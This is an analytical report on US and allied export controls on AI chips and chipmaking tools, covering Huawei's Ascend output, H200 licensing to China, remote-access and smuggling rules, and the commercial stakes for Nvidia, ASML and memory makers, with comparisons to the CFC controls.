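Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is the same as the figure McGuire had chosen to be implausibly high. The estimates probably differ partly because of their assumptions about memory. SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million logic dies but would lack the HBM to turn most of them into chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls HBM "the bottleneck" in its subtitle. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei drew on a very large stock of foreign memory. Chinese firms had bought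 about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect, including an estimated 7 million that Samsung shipped in December 2024.

Many of the AI chips Huawei sold in 2025 relied on foreign-made parts. A teardown of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C uses two, so that would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips if every die worked.

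Epoch AI divides its estimate for 2026 by type of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply.
- 430,000 of the older 910C use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 more 950DT chips use smuggled HBM.

The 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Without foreign HBM, Huawei could make only the first and third types, or 990,000 chips. Each is about half as fast as an H100, so they amount to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI admits that the smuggling figures are speculative, but they account for a small part of the total.

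Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power China produces, which would put its total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia still makes about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, China makes about 3%.

These figures probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because they measure theoretical peak speed. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in systems of this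 kind. But each one takes about five times as many chips from Huawei's small supply.

### Memory, yield and tools

Huawei is likely to use up its stock of foreign HBM in 2026 and then depend on smuggling and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

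Yield, the share of dies that work, is the second limit. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same density of defects, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12%:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

This probably explains why Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. By the same formula, this would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. The 70% is an assumption, so these are not measured yields. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*.

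The third limit is tools. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy EUV machines, so it has to print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which takes longer and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's disadvantage to last until at least 2030.

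Huawei hopes to get around it by stacking one layer of logic on another. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers together. Its share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip before 2030.

By then, Chinese output could be much larger. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about memory. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These long-range forecasts deserve some caution because, if Epoch AI is right about 2025, most of the published estimates for that year were far too low.

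### The CFC shares and the chip shares

The European Community, the United States and Japan together made about 85% of the world's CFCs in 1986. The states behind today's AI chips have a larger share, about 97% of computing power. But that figure depends heavily on the measure used, as comparing Huawei with Nvidia shows.

| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 18% | 25% |
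| Computing power | about 5% | under 4% |
| Revenue | about 5% | not available |

Huawei gained on Nvidia in the number of chips but lost ground in computing power because Nvidia's chips improved faster. The revenue figure compares Huawei's $7.5 billion for 2025, from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, with Nvidia's reported sales of AI computing hardware and related services, adjusted to a full year. It reflects prices as well as output. The choice of measure mattered much less for CFCs, because the Montreal Protocol's weights for them ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0, while one of Nvidia's current chips has nearly seven times the computing power of one of Huawei's.

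The CFC shares could also be added together, because each country made the same finished product. Taiwan's 90% of fabrication and the Netherlands' 100% of EUV machines cannot be added, because they are shares of different steps, all of which are needed to make a chip. Either government could halt much of the world's production alone, which no CFC producer could have done in 1986. Taiwan could do it far sooner, because the machines ASML has already delivered would keep running.

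Chip shares also go out of date faster than CFC shares did. World production of the two main CFCs was about the same in 1987 as in 1974. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so China would have to more than double its output every year to keep its 3%.

For export denial, that 3% has to be compared with the needs of the buyer, China, which is also the main outside producer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to AI computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including foreign chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. China's own production in 2026 equals about two-fifths of that total.

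## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, 2018–2026

Long before AI chips existed, Western governments coordinated controls on strategic exports through a club called CoCom, which lasted until 1994. Its members included the United States, Japan and most NATO allies, and any member could veto a sensitive export to the Soviet bloc. They met regularly in Paris to agree which computers, machine tools and telecommunications equipment to hold back. CoCom had no treaty because some governments preferred to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

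*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study, traces how CoCom's lists grew, how restricted goods got past the controls and how suppliers departed from what they had agreed. American officials first concentrated on products with a military use, but in the late 1970s they shifted their focus to know-how, and the Defense Department listed fifteen broad fields of critical technology. A 1976 report behind that list argued for controlling computers even in commercial use, because they added to the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave member governments more reason to allow sales.

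Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. In 1987 American analysts found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and an investigation led back to the two firms. Frustrated with its partners' enforcement, the United States imposed extraterritorial controls on them, which caused political crises in its alliances.

CoCom's effect is hard to measure. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own work, and the CIA found soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets put integrated circuits into weapons faster than expected. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's poor use of the technology it obtained. Chinese firms are much better at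 using what they get, so a leak of the same size should help China more.

Governments could not impose the chip controls through CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. The arrangement has 42 participating states, including Russia, and all of them must agree before an item goes on its list. Allen and Goldston write that additions usually come only once a year and can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Russia has obstructed updates as its relations with the West have worsened. The founding document also bars the arrangement from targeting any state or group of states, which rules out a measure aimed at China. Members can still export a listed item anywhere, because each government decides on its own licences. Some members now coordinate informally without Russia, an approach they call "Wassenaar minus one".

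### From single companies to a whole industry

In 2018 Congress gave the president broad, permanent authority over exports. The first Trump administration targeted individual Chinese companies, cutting off the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei from American technology. The Dutch government decided not to license exports of ASML's EUV machines to China. Because no other company makes these machines, that decision alone kept them out of China.

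On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its export controls to the whole Chinese chip industry. The new rules barred the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone in China. They also required a licence for almost any item under American jurisdiction meant for a Chinese factory making advanced chips, and they barred Americans anywhere from supporting such a factory, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. "Advanced" meant logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. The United States had previously used controls of this kind only for weapons of mass destruction.

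Under the rules, an AI chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia could therefore slow the connection and keep selling without a licence. The Commerce Department later admitted that the substitutes offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which startled American investors in January 2025, on H800 chips, one of these substitutes.

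In October 2023 the department dropped interconnect bandwidth and added a limit on performance density, a chip's performance relative to its area. If a designer split a restricted chip into two halves, each with half the performance, both might fall below the old performance limit, but their density would not change. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) adds that the department began requiring licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The rules also covered shipments to more than 40 countries, because goods could reach China through them.

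The chip rules were growing, as CoCom's lists had, but mostly to correct a poor measurement and close routes around the controls. American officials in the 1970s, by contrast, had broadened their idea of what was dangerous.

### Japan and the Netherlands write their own rules

After the October 2022 rules, an American official told Reuters that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined. American toolmakers had lost Chinese customers whom Japanese and Dutch firms could still supply. In 2023 the United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, which Allen and Goldston describe only as a "reported" deal. Each of the three governments wrote its own rules, whereas the nuclear suppliers had published one text that all of them applied.

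Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a foreign trade law of 1949. The Dutch regulation of June 2023 relied on a European Union provision that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The national systems differed in more than the choice of machines:

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for listed chipmaking tools | yes | yes | yes |
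| Chip controls that apply to China as a whole | yes | no | no |
| Blacklist that covers Chinese chip firms | yes | no | no, its list is for weapons programmes and some military uses |
| Claim over goods that foreigners make abroad | yes | no | no |

These differences let Chinese factories avoid some of the restrictions. American engineers needed a licence to service machines at advanced Chinese factories, but the allies mostly had no equivalent rule for their own citizens. In 2025 the second Trump administration was still negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining their companies' machines in China.

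The United States sometimes followed its partners. In October 2023 it added chipmaking tools to its own control list, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes as an apparent attempt at parity with the Japanese and Dutch rules. This is some of the best evidence that the three countries act as a club, since the leading member adjusted its list to match its partners'.

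### American law in foreign factories

Where other governments had no matching rule, the United States used the foreign direct product rule. For example, if TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, the United States requires a licence even though the chip never crosses its border. It treats the chip as a product of American technology because TSMC makes it on machines from American suppliers.

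The October 2022 rules added two versions of the American claim to control foreign-made goods produced with American technology. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the claim to chipmaking machines made abroad. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and put 140 companies on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.

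The department exempted exports from states with comparable controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan. This resembles what Olson calls a selective incentive, because a government that controls its own firms' exports makes the licensing decisions itself instead of leaving them to American officials. But the United States decides which states qualify and can revise that decision without their consent, whereas France could block any change in the London nuclear group.

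The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Certain allies and small orders, such as those from universities, were exempt, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The rule also covered the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it replaced the tiers with case-by-case dealings. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, gained favourable treatment in July 2026, and the Commerce Department now presumes that it will approve exports of most advanced chips there.

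A companion rule from January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), stayed in force. It tightened the checks that contract chipmakers must carry out on customers. The need for these checks had become clear when TSMC dies ended up with Huawei.

### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the American government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which stayed off limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X,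 and began judging each application separately.

Sales came with conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* sets out:

- Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the company shipped to American customers.
- They could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.
- Chinese customers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
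- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

The government collected its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States for testing. That detour reportedly added to Chinese officials' fear that the chips contained hidden vulnerabilities.

The department approved the export of 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to send, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. McGuire, the former American official, called the four companies' 31% share of the approved chips "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. His criticism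 is slightly weakened because some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after getting their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) points out.

An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100. If each AMD chip is also counted as one H100, the approvals came to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and nearly a third of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates China can use, including rented capacity.

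Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy them but none had received any, partly because the Chinese government had advised against buying them, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, testified to Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

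H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August under China's own import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing wanted its technology companies to use domestic chips. For much of 2026, China's government did more than the American government to keep H200s out of the country, so the small sales are weak evidence of whether American denial works.

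Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to Chinese customers for the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping without explaining why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales or the Hong Kong count is too high.

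### Rented chips and smuggled chips

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one abroad. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

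The Commerce Department had long advised that selling computing power was outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. In November 2026 it reversed that position. Under a rule in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is about 750 chips:

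12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750

Suppliers must identify the data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knew it needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large order, but a Chinese firm could perhaps still rent from several unconnected centres.

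The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. In its announcement, the department described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The department had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power, so the rule may face a legal challenge.

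Smuggling is harder to measure than renting. Import figures do not show whether chips stay in a Malaysian data centre or move on to China, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer that rents computing power to Chinese firms. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to it the next month.

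The department did not put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

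A former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China. If he is right, the strictest part of the controls did not stop these companies from using the chips. But he made the claim in a post on X, and even if the companies used the chips, they could have either smuggled or rented them.

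### What the controls have changed

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides some of the clearest evidence that denying supply has an effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 would be little more than half as large without foreign HBM. But the effect has been slow to arrive because China had a stockpile. Samsung shipped more than half of it in the month Washington announced the controls, and Huawei was still building chips with it in 2026.

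DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the controls than it first seemed. Its R1 model used chips that were legal to buy before October 2023, and an earlier model reportedly used chips stockpiled before October 2022. The company's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that it still needed foreign ones.

None of these facts isolates the effect of the controls. China was already behind in chipmaking in 2022, its government has since discouraged purchases that Washington would allow, and nobody can observe how many chips SMIC would have made with EUV machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points to Huawei, which recovered from American restrictions by developing its own technology and entering new markets. Its recovery shows that restrictions can push a company to innovate, but Huawei might have grown faster with unrestricted access to TSMC.

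### How far this is a club

Chip controls are largely American law applied abroad. American firms design nearly all the leading AI chips, so Washington can set the terms of sale alone and needs other governments mainly to watch the factories and data centres on their territory. It reopened sales to China in December 2025 through an understanding with Xi Jinping. Members of the Australia Group, by contrast, must consult a partner before approving an export that the partner has refused.

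Chipmaking tools fit the supplier-club model better than chips do, because the Netherlands and Japan make machines that American firms cannot replace. The three governments have broadly the same aim, but each has decided its own export restrictions. They have no common list of controlled tools and have announced no duty to tell one another when they refuse an export license. The Pax Silica declaration, which the United States launched with several partners in December 2025, concerns secure supply chains for AI and does not include a common control list.

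Congress may soon make the arrangement less voluntary. The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools, with a possible 90-day extension. If talks failed and the Commerce Department judged that further delay would harm national security, the department would have to restrict foreign-made machines itself. The bill covers immersion lithography, the best technology still partly available to China, as well as repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

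The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the MATCH Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip licences, and the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for advanced chips. By early December the two chambers had not agreed on the final text. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the measures without endorsing them.

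The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on making sure the MATCH Act would not pass. His ministry had already called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Germany also objects to the bill, and European governments are more worried about Russia than China, according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026).

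The Dutch politician Bart Groothuis has complained that Washington wants to stop European sales of chipmaking machines to China while letting American firms sell AI chips there. Supporters of the H200 sales could answer that a machine lets China make chips for years, while a chip provides only its own computing power. But when a government lets its own firms sell to a buyer it asks other countries to refuse, those countries have reason to doubt that their sacrifice serves a common purpose.

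## What chip and toolmaking companies gain and lose from controls

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled to $25 billion in the year to January 2025, despite two rounds of American export controls. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual accounts, counts revenue by where the customer is headquartered. The last two rows below come from the company's quarterly filings.

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
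|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | 6% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $7.9 billion | 8% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in the year to January 2022, before the controls, to 21.5% a year later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Nvidia has since changed how it calculates this share. For the year to January 2025, the new method gives 19%, compared with the 13% reported in *Nvidia says it's missing out on China sales* (Duffy, 2025).

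The $7.9 billion for the quarter to July 2026 counts sales to customers headquartered in China, not chips shipped there. Nvidia warns that the final buyer may be in a different country, so a Chinese server maker could be selling abroad. The figure also includes gaming chips, but Nvidia's sales outside data centres totalled only $7.2 billion that quarter, so at least $0.7 billion from Chinese customers was for data-centre products.

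### Chips designed to fit the rules

In November 2023, after Washington had extended its export controls to the H800, a chip the earlier rules had allowed, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was designing new products for China that would comply with the tighter rules. She called this "a significant process". One of those products was the H20, which the Trump administration also restricted in April 2025.

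Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell from $9.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next, though its total revenue rose that quarter. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion, and Duffy estimates the first quarter's cost at around $7 billion, including lost sales. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20 chips to a customer outside China, but the H20 was built to satisfy one country's export rules and has few other buyers.

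*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticises the government for penalising companies that designed products to comply with its rules. The criticism is fair as far as the companies' planning goes, but the H800 had also complied with the 2022 rules, and it undermined them.

By December 2025 Huang wanted Nvidia to stop making weaker chips for China. "They won't accept that," he said of Chinese buyers (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He told reporters that he supported export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first, but that Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips it could.

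### What Nvidia and AMD asked for

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators on 3 December 2025. That day Bloomberg reported that Congress would drop limits on overseas chip sales from the annual defence bill, and called it a win for Nvidia's lobbying. A bipartisan group of six senators responded the next day with the SAFE Chips Act. For at least 30 months, it would have required officials to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than those already permitted. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said her company already had licences for China and would pay the government 15% on the sales, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

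Within days, the president allowed Nvidia to sell the H200. Financial Express reports that Kessler, the export-control official, said in January that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Huang's argument. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but Trump never agreed.

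Nvidia's position weakened considerably in November 2026. Huang resigned after reports of, among other things, a relationship with an executive at an Nvidia customer that was under investigation for smuggling chips. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him. While he was out, the company ended its licensed shipments to China and formed a board committee on national security and export controls. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators.

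Huang told senators on 3 December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). House members had also asked him about Nvidia's reported $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom. Huang said the White House had solicited it, according to a Republican committee chairman in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The donation gives other governments another reason to wonder whose interests the licences serve, though it does not show that Nvidia bought a change in policy.

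### When an ally's firm can take the order

ASML sold a larger share of its machines to China after the controls began. Chinese firms bought about 15% of its equipment in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a commentary against the MATCH Act. The Dutch government restricted ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, in 2023. Chinese factories probably bought what they still could in case the rules tightened again. By one estimate, they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

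China's share has since fallen. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 23% of its equipment sales in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan depend on China even more, according to the commentary.

A toolmaker stands to lose most from a rule that binds it but not its foreign rivals. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the difference in servicing rules "a major gap". If an American etching machine breaks at an advanced Chinese factory, its maker cannot send an engineer, but a Japanese company can still send one to repair its own machines. The factory then has good reason to buy Japanese whenever it has a choice, including for older production lines that American companies are still allowed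 to supply. The American company would lose years of business with very little loss to China.

A company in that position can ask its government either to relax the rule or to make other countries adopt it. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, calls the 2023 alignment of the three governments a political success. But the alignment left enough gaps that Congress has tried to make other countries adopt US controls through the MATCH Act.

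Even under equal rules, though, most of the new losses would fall on Dutch and Japanese firms. After an amendment removed one type of etching machine, DUV lithography was the only equipment the bill would ban from all of China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* identifies the affected machines as those made by ASML and Japan's Nikon. The bill would also restrict sales, spare parts and servicing at five Chinese companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. American toolmakers already face many of these restrictions.

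The unequal treatment of American toolmakers has therefore led to a bill that gives ASML grounds to complain. A Dutch lawmaker called the bill "disastrous" for the company. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of European trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of a POLITICO report. Germany has a stake because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the burden would fall disproportionately on European firms. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said nothing was leaking through existing European controls and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing".

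"Disastrous" may be too strong for the next few years. ASML expects orders to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028, so it could sell some of the machines meant for China to other customers. But much of that demand is for EUV machines, and a factory built for one kind of machine can't easily switch to the other.

### Memory makers and Chinese firms

The three big memory makers have probably lost less than the toolmakers. Their high-bandwidth memory is sold out, so when they refuse a Chinese buyer, they can sell the same memory to another customer.

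Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could even gain from the MATCH Act, because CXMT and YMTC are their Chinese competitors. Hindustan Times warns that the bill would hold back new Chinese supply of older kinds of memory just when buyers are counting on it to bring down soaring prices. That would hurt computer makers but allow the three companies to charge more.

American controls and Beijing's import limits have left Chinese chip designers with fewer foreign competitors at home. Shares in Cambricon rose 144% in the year to December 2025. Moore Threads, founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion) that month, and its shares rose 500% when they began trading. These gains reflect investors' expectations and are not evidence of what the companies could make. The effect on SMIC is more mixed, because it has gained orders that might have gone to TSMC but cannot buy the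 machines it needs to fill them well.

### Would DuPont's reasoning work for Nvidia?

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because it earned little from the chemicals and hoped to sell their replacements. Nvidia's position in 2026 differs in most of the ways that mattered to DuPont's decision.

| | DuPont and CFCs, 1986 | Nvidia and AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after tax | about 3% of CFC sales | about 56% of all sales |
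| A dearer substitute for the same customers | yes, after years of development | no, newer chips are banned for China too |
| Threat of harsher rules at home | yes, from the EPA | yes, from Congress |
| Rivals bound by the same limits | yes, under a treaty | American rivals yes, Huawei no |

The profit figure covers the quarter to July 2026, when Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion and a gross margin of 75%. It excludes gains on the company's investments.

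The substitute makes the biggest difference. DuPont could hope to sell its substitutes to the customers who lost their CFCs. Nvidia's dearer products are its Blackwell and Rubin chips, but a Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 cannot buy those either. It can turn to Huawei or to a smuggler, or rent chips abroad. (If it rents, Nvidia still gets a sale, to the owner of the data centre. The American rule of November 2026 threatens that business as well.)

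The threat of tighter limits from Congress gives Nvidia a reason to accept a moderate rule that lasts. Several bills would restrict its exports further, and the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee plans more hearings once his party takes control of Congress in January. But the CFC treaty bound DuPont's foreign rivals too, whereas no agreement among suppliers would hold back Nvidia's rival Huawei, which is based in the country the controls target.

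Nvidia can do without sales to China for now, because it is short of chips rather than customers. In August it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China. Revenue was $115.8 billion, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. Licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion of that, so Nvidia would have beaten its forecast without them. Those sales were about 2% of revenue, and CFCs made up the same share of DuPont's sales.

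However, Nvidia also cares about sales beyond the current quarter. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, equal to about 13% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its July rate. If the shortage ends, Nvidia will lose a sale each time it refuses a Chinese order, and Huawei may by then be able to fill that order.

### Do sales slow Chinese chipmaking or speed it up?

Huang argues that banning sales pushes China to build its own industry, while selling keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this to a drug dealer's strategy of getting the customer hooked. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, disagrees. In January 2026 he wrote that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", arguing that China will build its own industry either way and that American chips only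 help it in the meantime. Both views appear in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Huang and Amodei both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

ITIF makes the fullest case for Huang's side in a spring 2025 article, which includes no funding disclosure. It argues that American companies need foreign revenue to pay for research, and that Chinese firms now have more reason to replace them and a bigger market to sell to. Its main example is Huawei, which moved production of its Ascend chips from TSMC to mainland China after American restrictions and was then about to release the 910C. But the 910C contains TSMC dies and South Korean memory, so it is better evidence that the controls leaked than that they created a Chinese replacement.

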